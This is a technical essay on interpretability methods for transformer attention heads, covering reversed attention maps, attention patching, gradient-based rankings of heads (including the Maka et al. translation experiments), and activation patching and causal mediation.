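Katz and Wolf's simplest example is a prompt that already contains the answer. They gave GPT2-small the words "Cherry tomato is a type of" with "tomato" as the target, and plotted head 2 in layer 11, which had the second-largest map of the model's 144 heads. The head's forward attention went mostly to a line break at the start of the text. The entry for "tomato" stood out in the reversed map's row for "of". The sign rule implies that training would move the query of "of" and the key of "tomato" towards each other. Katz and Wolf add that it would move the query away from the key of the line break. The sink arithmetic above predicts this even if the line break does no harm.

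They then changed the target to "cherry" and left everything else alone. The same head still had one of the largest maps, but its strong entry moved to the column for "Cherry". The forward map was identical in both cases because the prompt was the same, and only the error signal had changed.

This head is probably in the last layer, so little computation happens between it and the prediction. A strongly negative entry for "tomato" then means that what the head copies from that position favours the answer "tomato" more than what it copies from other positions. The move to "Cherry" is consistent with a head that copies words into the prediction, but two targets on one prompt are weak evidence of this.

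The second example uses the Italy prompt. In GPT2-xl, head 8 of layer 30 gives fairly high forward attention to both "Italy" and "France". With "Paris" as the target, its reversed map strengthens the link from "of" to "France" and weakens the link to "Italy". With "Rome" as the target, the two swap. (The appendix's discussion of these maps mentions scores on "Paris" and "Rome", which aren't in the prompt. The captions correctly name "France" and "Italy".)

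How surprising is the swap? Some change of sign between targets is unavoidable. The model's probabilities for all possible next tokens sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero. Writing $R^{(t)}$ for the map with target $t$, it follows that

$$\sum_t p(t)\,R^{(t)} = 0$$

Any entry that is negative for one target must therefore be positive for at least one other, but the formula doesn't determine which targets will have opposite signs, or for which words. In this head, a French city and an Italian one had opposite signs for the two country names, which makes the example more convincing than a mere change of sign would be.

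Comparing two targets also gives a cleaner map than either target alone. The loss for "Paris" minus the loss for "Rome" equals the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", because the term that involves the rest of the vocabulary cancels. The difference between the maps, $R^{(\text{Paris})} - R^{(\text{Rome})}$, is therefore the gradient of that difference in logits. Its negative entries mark the links that, if strengthened, would favour "Paris" over "Rome", and anything that makes all city names more likely cancels. Katz and Wolf show their maps side by side without subtracting them, but once both maps are computed, subtracting them requires no further backward pass.

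The choice of target also affects how strong the maps look. The backward pass starts from the model's output probabilities, with one subtracted from the target's, so all the maps fade as the target's probability approaches one. If the target is "Florence" and the model gives it a probability of 0.99, every head's map will be faint, including those of the heads that produced the answer. This doesn't matter much when comparing heads within one prompt, because all their maps start from the same derivatives. In a comparison between prompts, a faint map may only mean that the model was confident and right.

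OPT-350m gave a similar result to GPT2-xl on the Italy prompt. It answered "Rome", and with "Paris" as the target, its strongest map, from head 5 of layer 22, strengthened "France" and weakened "Italy". The map of the eleventh-ranked head, plotted on the top head's colour scale, is nearly blank because its gradients are tiny by comparison. On its own scale it would probably show some pattern, since software stretches the colours to fit the values, and a reader might take it as seriously as the first map. Only ten of the 384 heads, under 3%, rank above it, so very few maps may be worth reading on this prompt.

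### What training would change and what the head does

Katz and Wolf say the tomato example doesn't necessarily explain the head's function. They describe the map as showing how gradient descent pushes the head toward a new function, recalling information from "tomato". They leave the roles of individual heads to future work.

In the normal run, this head was mostly attending to a line break, so it may have been contributing little to the prediction. Its strong map shows that redirecting some of that attention would help. A head that already sends all its attention to the right token has nothing to redirect, so its map is blank. Someone who reads $R$ as showing what each head does could therefore credit the first head and overlook the second.

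The target matters for the same reason. When OPT-350m answered "Rome" and the target was "Paris", the maps showed what would push the model away from its answer, but not why it gave that answer. To explain an answer, it is more natural to use that answer as the target. Katz and Wolf did this in the opening example, using "Florence" after GPT2-xl had answered "Florence". Even then, the map shows which shifts of attention would make "Florence" more likely, and these may not involve the links that made it the top answer.

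The plotted maps were also selected, since they come from top-ranked heads on prompts with an obvious right reading. With 1,200 heads to choose from, a few are likely to have sensible-looking maps even if most don't. A better test is to use all the maps without looking at them and see whether the model improves.

### Attention patching

Katz and Wolf tested their reading of the maps with attention patching. They took 25 solved examples of a task, such as capitalizing a word, and formatted them all the same way, with a question word after "Q:" and the answer to be predicted after "A:". They ran each example forward and backward with the right answer as the target, then averaged each head's 25 reversed attention maps. On new prompts, they multiplied each head's averaged map by −30 and added the result to the head's forward attention. They patched all the heads at once and didn't change any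 weights.

All the prompts for a task need to be the same length, because the software can only average and add matrices of the same size. An averaged map has one row and one column per position and no information about which words will fill those positions. Patching with it can strengthen the link from the last token to the fourth, for example, but not the link from the last token to whichever word is a country. Patching therefore tests whether the maps of different prompts have similar patterns across positions.

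The constant works like a learning rate, and the paper calls it that. It was set to −30 for both models and all tasks, without tuning it for each. The paper reports that reversed maps need a negative constant to improve the model, while forward maps need a positive one. This supports the sign rule in practice. Calculus guarantees the rule only for tiny changes, and a patch thirty times the size of the gradient is well outside that range.

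#### Before or after the softmax

Katz and Wolf never state outright where to add the reversed map, which anyone repeating the experiment needs to know. Their wording implies that they add it after the softmax, because they define forward attention as the softmax's output and describe adding the reversed map to the "forward pass attention map".

Adding a patch of this size before the softmax has a very different effect from adding it after. For a head of width 64, the row in the worked example becomes $(-1.42, 1.47, -0.05)$ after multiplication by −30. Adding it to the scaled scores before the softmax would turn the weights $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ into $(0.15, 0.77, 0.08)$, which is still ordinary attention. Adding it after the softmax gives $(-0.72, 1.67, 0.05)$. The row still sums to one, because rows of $R$ sum to zero, and no token draws on a later one. But the head now subtracts 0.72 times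 token 1's value vector from its output, which is impossible with softmax weights because they are never negative. These numbers are made up and real entries may be much smaller, but patching after the softmax can still push a head well beyond what it could do by changing its attention.

It may seem wrong to add a gradient for scores to a matrix of weights. For a small step, it works anyway. Adding $-cR$ to the weights in row $i$, for a small positive $c$, changes the loss by approximately

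$$-c\sum_j E_{ij}R_{ij} = -\frac{c}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}E_{ij}^2 - m_i^2\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the attention-weighted variance of $E$ along the row. A variance is never negative, so the loss falls, or stays the same if all the tokens that receive attention are equally useful. In the example, the variance is 0.974, and dividing by 8 gives a fall of 0.122 per unit of $c$.

This guarantee applies only to small steps and to a prompt's own maps. Attention patching uses large steps and maps averaged over other prompts, so its effect was worth measuring.

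#### Results

The table gives accuracy on four tasks when the prompt contains no solved examples. The last column instead gives the unpatched model's accuracy when the prompt contains ten.

| Task | Model | No patch | Forward maps added | Reversed maps added | Ten examples, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize | GPT2-xl | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Capitalize | OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
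| Choose middle of 3 | GPT2-xl | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Choose middle of 3 | OPT-1.3B | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Next item | GPT2-xl | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Next item | OPT-1.3B | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Antonym | GPT2-xl | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Antonym | OPT-1.3B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Some of these gains are very large. A bare prompt like "Q: cow A:" doesn't indicate that the answer should be "Cow", and GPT2-xl gets none of these prompts right without the patch and 94% right with it.

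The largest gains came on tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, apart from capitalization. Besides the two in the table, these include picking the adjective from three words, where accuracy rose from 0.47 to 1.00 in GPT2-xl and from 0.22 to 0.96 in OPT-1.3B. Strengthening the link from the last token to the position of the question word or the list helps a great deal on such tasks, and an averaged map can express that change. For an antonym, the model also has to find the word's opposite. Two OPT-1.3B results fit this explanation less well. Accuracy jumped on "next item", where the answer to "12" is "13", but rose only from 0.05 to 0.07 on the past tense of verbs, where the answer is nearly the same word as the question.

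Patching and solved examples can also work together. With one example in the prompt, GPT2-xl found 18% of antonyms, and the patch raised this to 56%, about as many as it finds with ten examples and no patch. The example may have shown the model what kind of answer to give, which the patch could not do by itself.

On two other tasks, naming a landmark's country and translating English to French, OPT-1.3B's accuracy stayed at 0.00 with the patch when the prompt had no examples. GPT2-xl also stayed at 0.00 on the landmark task without examples. With one example, the patch raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy on that task from 0.25 to 0.47 and GPT2-xl's from 0.31 to 0.39, but with ten examples it lowered OPT-1.3B's from 0.50 to 0.42. On translation, OPT-1.3B's best patched accuracy was 0.04, with five examples. Both models probably lacked the ability to translate, since neither exceeded 0.03 without the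 patch, even with ten examples.

Katz and Wolf conclude that patching achieves results similar to putting examples in the prompt. This is roughly true for "capitalize" and "choose middle of 3", but not for antonyms in GPT2-xl. They also present patching as a way to avoid giving the model examples to learn from. The patched prompts contain no examples, but the maps were made from 25 solved ones, so the patch draws on more information about the task than a prompt with ten examples.

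#### The forward-attention baseline

As a comparison, Katz and Wolf averaged forward maps over the same number of examples and added those, multiplied by 1. This barely helped with the bare prompts in the table, and usually lowered accuracy. It worked much better with one example in the prompt. GPT2-xl's accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.43 on antonyms and from 0.28 to 0.66 on "next item", close to the 0.72 it reached with reversed maps. Some of the benefit of patching is therefore available without gradients. They suggest that averaging strengthens patterns the examples share and removes noise caused by the lack of context.

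The baseline was also unstable. On "choose middle of 3" with ten examples in the prompt, GPT2-xl's score fell from 0.97 to 0.00. The likely reason is that the baseline changes the size of each head's output. Rows of forward attention sum to one, so adding an averaged forward map after the softmax makes every row sum to two, and each head can then add as much as twice its usual output to the residual stream. Adding a reversed map doesn't change the row sums. The baseline therefore differs from the reversed patch in its row sums as well as in the map it uses, and its failures may have little to do with which positions the forward maps attend to. Averaging the two forward maps instead of summing them would have kept each row's sum at one and made the comparison fairer.

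The collapse also fits with the addition coming after the softmax. Before the softmax, the same baseline would have added a number between zero and one to each scaled score. That would change the ratio between two attention weights in the same row by a factor of at most 2.7, a mild change for any single head, although the effects could build up over 48 layers.

#### What patching says about the maps

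Katz and Wolf offer the experiment as confirmation that reversed attention reflects the attention the model "desires", not as a practical method. They note that their implementation is tied to one prompt format and that full gradient descent outperforms it. "Desires" is stronger than the results support, because the maps come from a loss whose target the experimenter supplied, so they describe attention that would serve that target. The results do support the claim that, on several simple tasks, the maps of all heads taken together point in a useful direction, and that this direction carries over from 25 prompts to new ones with the same layout.

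The experiment doesn't test whether heads with larger maps matter more. Each head received its own map at its original size, so large maps contributed most to the patch, but the gains could have come from a few strong heads or from hundreds of weak ones that happened to shift the prediction in the same direction. The paper doesn't report patching only the heads with the largest maps and then only those with the smallest, which would have separated these possibilities. It also doesn't report giving each head another head's map, which would have tested whether it matters which head receives which map.

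## Turning maps into a ranking of heads

To rank heads by reversed attention, one reduces each map to a single number and combines those numbers over a set of prompts. Katz and Wolf take 25 examples of a task and run a separate backward pass on each. They compute the norm of every head's map, average each head's 25 norms, and sort the heads from highest to lowest. For head $h$ and prompts $n = 1, \dots, N$, the score is

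$$s_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert R_h^{(n)}\rVert$$

They keep a third of each task's examples out of this step and use them only for testing.

Katz and Wolf write only "norm", which for a matrix usually means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding up the entries would not work, because every row of $R$ sums to zero, so every head would get a total of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the parts of a model that carry out a task, does add up its gradient scores over token positions, but those scores are products of a gradient and a change in activation, which need not sum to zero.

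Summing the absolute values of the entries instead can give a different order. A map with two entries of 0.1 and −0.1 has a Frobenius norm of 0.141 and an absolute sum of 0.2. A map with twenty entries of size 0.02 has a smaller norm, 0.089, but a larger sum, 0.4. The Frobenius norm therefore favours heads with a few strong links over heads with many weak ones.

### Averaging norms or averaging maps

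One could also average the maps first and take the norm of the result, but then entries with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the task is to pick the alphabetically first of three words, and a head's last row has these entries for the three words on three prompts:

$$(-0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.2), \quad (0.2,\ -0.4,\ 0.2), \quad (0.2,\ 0.2,\ -0.4)$$

The head responds strongly to the right word in every example, but that word's position changes. Each row has a norm of 0.49, so the average norm is also 0.49, but the averaged map is zero because the entries cancel. If the task were to pick the middle word, the negative entry would stay in one column and nothing would cancel.

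Averaging norms avoids this problem and works for prompts of different lengths, whose maps cannot be added. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) similarly takes the absolute value of its gradient score to stop opposite signs from cancelling.

In circuit discovery, the search for the connections a model uses for a task, researchers usually work in the opposite order, averaging signed scores over many samples and then keeping the connections with the largest absolute averages (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). This makes sense for their scores because the sign shows whether a connection helps or hurts the right answer, so a connection whose sign keeps changing doesn't help consistently. But the sign of an entry in $R$ concerns a position in the prompt, and it can change merely because the words have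 moved.

Noise doesn't cancel when norms are averaged. If a head's maps have random signs, the norm of their average over 25 prompts is about a fifth of a single map's norm, while the average of their norms doesn't shrink. A head with large, erratic maps can therefore outrank one with smaller, consistent maps. Both numbers are worth computing when all prompts have the same length. The norm of the average divided by the average of the norms is close to one if the head's map has the same pattern on every prompt, and around 0.2 if 25 maps are unrelated.

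Katz and Wolf's appendix describes the forward-attention baseline as using the other order, which first averages the maps and then takes the norm. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't cancel, but averaging still spreads out a pattern that moves between positions, which lowers its norm. The comparison between the two rankings is therefore slightly uneven.

### Rows and layers

Katz and Wolf take the norm of the whole map, although the last row dominated in their tomato example. Using only the last row would take less memory and measure how the prediction depends on where the final token attends, but it would miss heads that move information between earlier tokens, such as a head that links each question in a few-shot prompt to its answer.

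The norm of the whole map is also biased, because small entries add up over a long prompt. If a head's last row has norm 0.05 and its other rows are all zeros, the norm of its map is 0.05. A head with 40 earlier rows of norm 0.01 has a map norm of about 0.063 and ranks higher, even if its last row is all zeros. Either the whole map or the last row can be used, but they measure different things, so a ranking should come with a note of which one it uses.

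Norms can be compared across layers directly, as Katz and Wolf do, or normalised within each layer first, as Michel and colleagues did in 2019 with an earlier gradient score. Suppose two heads in layer 5 have norms of 0.08 and 0.06, and two in layer 30 have norms of 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing each pair by its Euclidean length gives 0.8 and 0.6 in both layers, so the tenfold difference between the layers disappears.

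Raw norms have the advantage that all entries of $R$ share the same unit, the change in loss per unit of query-key product. The loss is more sensitive to a one-unit change in a layer with larger entries. But a one-unit change may be tiny in a layer where the products range over hundreds and large in one where they range over ten. Normalising makes most sense for choosing the best few heads within each layer. In a single ranking of the whole model, it can push a head from an unimportant layer to the top.

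### How many prompts

The more a head's norm varies between prompts, the more prompts are needed for a reliable average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average has a standard error of 10% with 25 prompts and 5% with 100. In that case, 25 prompts are enough to tell a strong head from a nearly blank one, but not to order two heads in the middle of the ranking whose norms differ by a few per cent. Katz and Wolf don't report how much their rankings change with a different set of 25 prompts.

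Circuits found with gradient scores, a related method, change when the prompts are resampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the overlap between such circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one circuit. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. A ranking of heads may be more stable, because a model has far fewer heads than connections.

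More prompts don't help if they mix several formats. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small on the task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. An average over both templates might describe neither, so it is safer to rank heads separately for each prompt format, at least until the rankings turn out to agree.

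### How the loss weights the prompts

Because maps fade as the model becomes sure of the target, an average of norms doesn't give each prompt equal weight. With log loss, one can calculate the effect exactly. Let $p$ be the probability of the target token and $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial \ell} = -(1-p)$$

By the chain rule, every map is $1-p$ times the map we would get with $-\ell$ as the loss. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the same factor for the leading term of a head's direct effect on the prediction.

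The table shows the factor for three losses.

| Probability of target | Log loss, $-\log p$ | Negative probability, $-p$ | Negative log-odds, $-\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.99 on 20 of the 25 prompts and 0.2 on the other five. The 20 confident prompts have a total weight of 0.2, and the five unsure ones have a total weight of 4. If the maps would otherwise be equally large, the five unsure prompts account for 95% of the ranking. A ranking meant to show which heads produce the right answers would then mostly reflect the cases where the model nearly failed. Log loss also gives almost full weight to prompts where the model gives the target almost no probability and may have no heads that could find it.

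This weighting can help find heads that could correct the model's mistakes, because it emphasizes the prompts the model gets wrong. To explain what the model already does well, it is better to use the log-odds, or to divide each prompt's norms by their sum over all heads. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), which scores heads to replace some of them during training, similarly removes the scale that all heads share at each update. However, when the target's probability is so close to one that a prompt's maps are mostly rounding error, dividing by the sum of their norms gives that error as much weight as a good map.

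### The model's own answer or another token

The model usually gives its own answer a fairly high probability, so log loss shrinks the maps most when that answer is the target.

When the target is another token, the maps are larger and mean something different. If GPT2-xl gave "Florence" a probability close to one and the target were "Paris", the gradient of the log loss would be almost the same as the gradient of the logit of "Florence" minus the logit of "Paris". The ranking would then show which heads could change the model's choice between these two cities, much as the difference between the maps for "Paris" and "Rome" does for that pair.

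The model's own answer and the right answer differ only on prompts the model gets wrong. Using the right answer on every prompt therefore mixes two measurements in one average. It measures which heads could strengthen the model's answer on prompts the model gets right, and which could replace that answer on the rest. One can avoid this by keeping only the prompts the model gets right, or by ranking the heads separately on each group.

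The maps can't rank heads if the target is the model's own full output distribution. The derivative for each logit is the token's probability minus its target probability, so every derivative is zero, and so is every map. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, has the same flaw. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs.

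A contrastive loss isolates a choice more directly by comparing the right token with a wrong one. If the loss is the difference between their logits, the backward pass starts from the same two derivatives on every prompt, however confident the model is. Contrast also matters for scores based on attention alone. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) proves that one head can attend more to a relevant document than another head does and still be worse at telling it apart from irrelevant ones.

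### A test on translation models

The best evidence on the choice of loss comes from machine translation. To translate "it" into German, a model has to choose between "er", "sie" and "es", and the noun that determines the choice may be in an earlier sentence. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) studied which heads help with this by setting how much of a head's attention goes to a chosen token.

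Their method changes only the score of that token before the softmax. For a desired share $C$ and scaled scores $H_{ik}$, the new score is

$$\tilde H_{ij} = \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\sum_{k\neq j}\exp(H_{ik})\right)$$

The other scores stay the same, so the weights on the other tokens keep their proportions. If a row has weights of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the second token must get 99%, the new weights are $(0.00875, 0.99, 0.00125)$. When the noun or pronoun consists of several tokens, the method divides the share between them.

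They then measured how often the model ranked the correct translation above versions with a wrong pronoun. A drop in this rate at $C = 0.01$ suggests that the model needs the head to attend to that token, and a gain at $C = 0.99$ suggests that more attention would help. They ignored drops at 0.99, which may only mean that the head lost information from other tokens.

In small translation models with six layers and eight heads per layer, some heads attended strongly to a relevant word, but forcing them to attend to it or ignore it made no difference. Another head normally ignored the relevant word, but forcing it to attend to the word raised accuracy by up to two percentage points.

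Forcing requires one full evaluation for each combination of a head and a kind of link between words. EuroLLM 9B, a language model that can translate, has 1,344 heads, so testing ten kinds of link would require 13,440 evaluations. On one set of pronoun examples, that would take 5,824 hours of GPU time. In September 2026, the same group proposed using gradients to choose which heads to force (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*).

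They computed the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention weights after the softmax, which is $E$ in the notation used here. For each link, such as the one from the pronoun to the noun, they took $-E_{ij}$, or its largest value if the words had several tokens, and averaged it over the examples. They then checked whether the head-link pairs with the highest averages were those that improved accuracy when the attention weight was forced to 99%. A pair counted as an improvement only if its gain exceeded the 99% confidence interval of the unmodified model's accuracy, about 0.8 points for EuroLLM 1.7B.

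#### What the choice of loss changed

Maka and colleagues scored each ranking by average precision. This is computed by going down the ranking and, at each pair that actually improves accuracy, recording the share of pairs so far that improve it. The average of these shares is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for a random one, roughly the share of all pairs that improve accuracy.

The table gives average precision for three of the seven losses compared. The log contrast subtracts the log-probability of the right word from that of the most likely wrong word. The margin loss does the same with plain probabilities, but is set to zero whenever the right word is more likely than any wrong word.

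| Model and test | Plain log loss | Log contrast | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, five sentences of context | 0.005 | 0.444 | 0.536 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, one sentence of context | 0.004 | 0.591 | 0.571 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns (five kinds of link only) | 0.001 | 0.467 | 0.561 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.020 | 0.544 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.012 | 0.625 | 0.680 |
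| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs | 0.356 | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.451 |

Plain log loss was nearly useless for pronouns. A likely reason is that a head can make "er", "sie" and "es" all more probable, which lowers the log loss without helping the model choose between them. Log loss did much better on verbs, where the model has to identify the main verb behind an English phrase like "I did". The wrong options there are mostly unrelated verbs, so a head that raises the probability of the right one is less likely to raise the others too.

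Most of the improvement came from the contrast. On EuroLLM 1.7B with five sentences of context, subtracting the wrong word raised average precision from 0.005 to 0.444. Restricting the log contrast to mistakes raised it to 0.485, and switching to plain probabilities gave 0.536. Another loss scored higher in some settings, but even there the margin loss placed all the useful pairs in the top 1% of the ranking.

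The margin loss counts only examples the model gets wrong. EuroLLM 1.7B chose the right German pronoun about 85% of the time, so only about 15% of the examples contributed to the averages. This suits an evaluation based on gains in accuracy, because accuracy can improve only on examples the model gets wrong.

The gradients predicted gains much better than losses. For the margin loss on EuroLLM 1.7B, the correlation between the gradient and the change in accuracy was 0.28 over all pairs and 0.70 over the pairs where forcing helped. Average attention correlated with the gains at only 0.16. When forcing hurts, the damage may come from the tokens that lost attention, and the gradient on the chosen link contains no information about them.

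#### Savings and a second task

To confirm the gains, Maka and colleagues forced only the top 3% of the ranked pairs. For EuroLLM 9B on German pronouns, this took 175 GPU hours instead of 5,824. Across their experiments, it saved more than 96% of the computation and let them cover 50 combinations of model, target language and grammatical problem. They found no statistically significant gains for two of the four grammatical problems, formality and inflection.

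They also trained four of the selected head-link pairs to attend as they had under forcing. One pair kept 2.72 of the 2.84 percentage points of the gain from forcing, while another kept only 1.00 of 3.58. General translation quality hardly changed.

To test the method outside translation, they used indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence like "Then, Tom and Anna went to the house. Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". EuroLLM 1.7B was right 99.9% of the time, which left the margin loss with almost no examples. They used the log contrast instead and measured the change in the difference between the two names' logits. The gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with this change, and average precision was 0.65. The top 3% of the ranking contained all 37 pairs that raised the difference by more than 0.60. (The appendix counts 53,760 evaluations for the full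 search, but 384 heads and 14 links make 5,376. The percentage saved is the same.)

#### Single examples and averages

The gradient applies near a head's usual share of attention, and for most heads a 99% share is far from that. To test whether the gradient stays reliable at other shares, Maka and colleagues set three heads to a series of attention shares between 1% and 99% and computed the gradient at each. The gradients of individual examples rose and fell irregularly, and some changed sign, but the gradient aggregated over all examples changed steadily in one direction. At least for these three heads, an average over many prompts is therefore a better guide to the effect of a large shift of attention than any single map.

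This result supports averaging signed gradients, but it doesn't directly support averaging norms. If a head's slope is positive on half the prompts and negative on the other half, the signed average is near zero but the average norm is still large. Averaging norms prevents useful patterns from cancelling when words change position, as in the alphabetical example, but it also keeps the irregular variation that Maka and colleagues removed. They could average signed values without useful patterns cancelling because they tracked a link between particular words, wherever those words appeared.

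### How far the translation results apply to reversed attention

Maka and colleagues rank heads by $E$, which can be large even for a token that the head ignores. For such a token, the matching entry in $R$ is close to zero, so ranking by the norm of $R$ could easily miss the underused heads they were looking for.

Neither matrix gives the slope of their intervention. If token $j$'s share of the attention rises and the other tokens shrink in proportion, the loss changes at the rate

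$$\frac{dL}{dA_{ij}} = \frac{E_{ij} - m_i}{1 - A_{ij}} = \frac{\sqrt{d_h}\,R_{ij}}{A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})}$$

$E$ alone leaves out what the head loses by attending less to the other tokens, and $R$ shrinks the slope when the token's share is close to zero or one. This formula needs only $A$ and $E$, so it would make sense to try it for predicting the effect of forcing. Maka and colleagues don't report testing it.

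They also score one link at a time, chosen because a linguist would expect it to matter. The norm of a whole map can be computed without that expectation, so it is easier to use on a new task, but it doesn't distinguish useful links from those unrelated to the question.

The tests also measure different things. Forcing measures how much a head could help if it attended to the right word. A head that already gives that word 99% of its attention can gain almost nothing, even if the model would fail without it. High average precision on this test is therefore not evidence that gradients find the heads whose removal does the most damage, or the heads that can do a task with the others switched off.

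The lesson about the loss is more likely to carry over, because both $E$ and $R$ start from the same error signal. If a loss rewards every plausible answer alike, its gradients will favour heads that make all of them more likely, whether one then computes $E$ or $R$. Katz and Wolf don't report trying a contrastive loss. Using one might improve their ranking, particularly on tasks where the wrong answers closely resemble the right one.

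## Measuring a head's importance by intervention

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change in a head's attention. Causal mediation, the main method Katz and Wolf compared their ranking with, instead makes a large change by overwriting a head's output and running the model again.

### Three runs of the model

Causal mediation estimates how much of a prompt's effect on the answer passes through one component. In language models, the usual way to measure this is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs:

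1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the probability of "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved output from the clean run.

If "Paris" is more likely in the third run than in the second, the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for each head gives every head a score.

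The corrupted prompt determines which information the test traces. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. A head whose output is the same on the original and corrupted prompts scores zero, however much the model's prediction depends on it.

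Zhang and Nanda show that this choice can change which heads appear important. In the name task with Tom and Anna, called indirect object identification, three "name mover" heads in GPT2-small copy the right name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second "Tom", but found all three with almost every technique they tried when they corrupted both names in the first sentence.

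### The average indirect effect

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) adapt patching to in-context learning. Their clean prompts contain solved examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, followed by a new word. The corrupted prompts shuffle the answers among the examples, so the examples no longer show the task. They average each head's output at the last token over the clean prompts and insert this average into the corrupted runs.

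Let $\tilde{x}_n$ be a corrupted prompt, $y_n$ its right answer and $\bar{a}_h$ the average output of head $h$ on clean prompts. For one task, the average indirect effect is

$$\text{AIE}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,p(y_n \mid \tilde{x}_n,\ a_h := \bar{a}_h) - p(y_n \mid \tilde{x}_n)\Big]$$

Suppose the correct antonym has probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 on three corrupted prompts, and patching one head raises them to 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18. The effects are 0.15, 0.02 and 0.13, so the head's AIE is 0.10. If patching another head gives 0.11, 0.19 and 0.05, that head's AIE is zero. Todd and colleagues also average over tasks to find heads that matter for many of them, while Katz and Wolf compute a separate ranking for each task.

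Vig and colleagues extended the method to attention heads in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in GPT-2. They changed the gender information in a prompt and measured how much of the resulting change in bias passed through each head. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains this measure as the "natural indirect effect" with the head as mediator. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers of every GPT-2 model Vig and colleagues tested.

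In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to study how GPT models recall facts. They corrupted the subject of a sentence by adding random noise to its token vectors, then restored activations from the clean run. Much of that work focused on feed-forward blocks. Todd and colleagues studied attention heads the following year.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the heads with the highest AIE encode the task. They summed the average outputs of the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads to form a "function vector". Adding this vector to the residual stream at layer 9 raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave only 9.5%, so selecting heads made a large difference. On prompts with shuffled examples, the function vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. The 39.1% accuracy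 without the vector shows that shuffling removes only part of the model's ability to do the task, which limits how much any head can restore.

Later work has applied the same procedure to more data. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads on 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to models that process images and text. Its clean prompts contain four examples of one relation, such as "above", and its corrupted prompts contain one example each of four different relations.

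### Heads that find objects in images

A raw change in probability is hard to compare between prompts, so recent studies often divide it by the total gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, use an image as the clean input and a copy with one object erased as the corrupted input. Their mediation fraction is

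$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{corrupted}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{corrupted}} - P_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $P$ is the model's perplexity on the right answer. A head that closes the whole gap scores 1, one that does nothing scores 0, and one that makes the answer worse has a negative score.

Every attention head in the language models of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 was scored on 50 images. Most scores were close to zero. The ten highest-scoring heads for naming an object and the ten for giving its position had only two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Removing high-scoring heads lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of low-scoring ones.

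*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with log loss in place of perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so the two versions give different numbers. If the log loss is 3 in the corrupted run, 2 in the patched run and 1 in the clean run, the head's fraction is 0.50 with log loss and 0.73 with perplexity. Both versions rank the heads in the same order on a single pair of inputs, but their rankings can differ after averaging over pairs.

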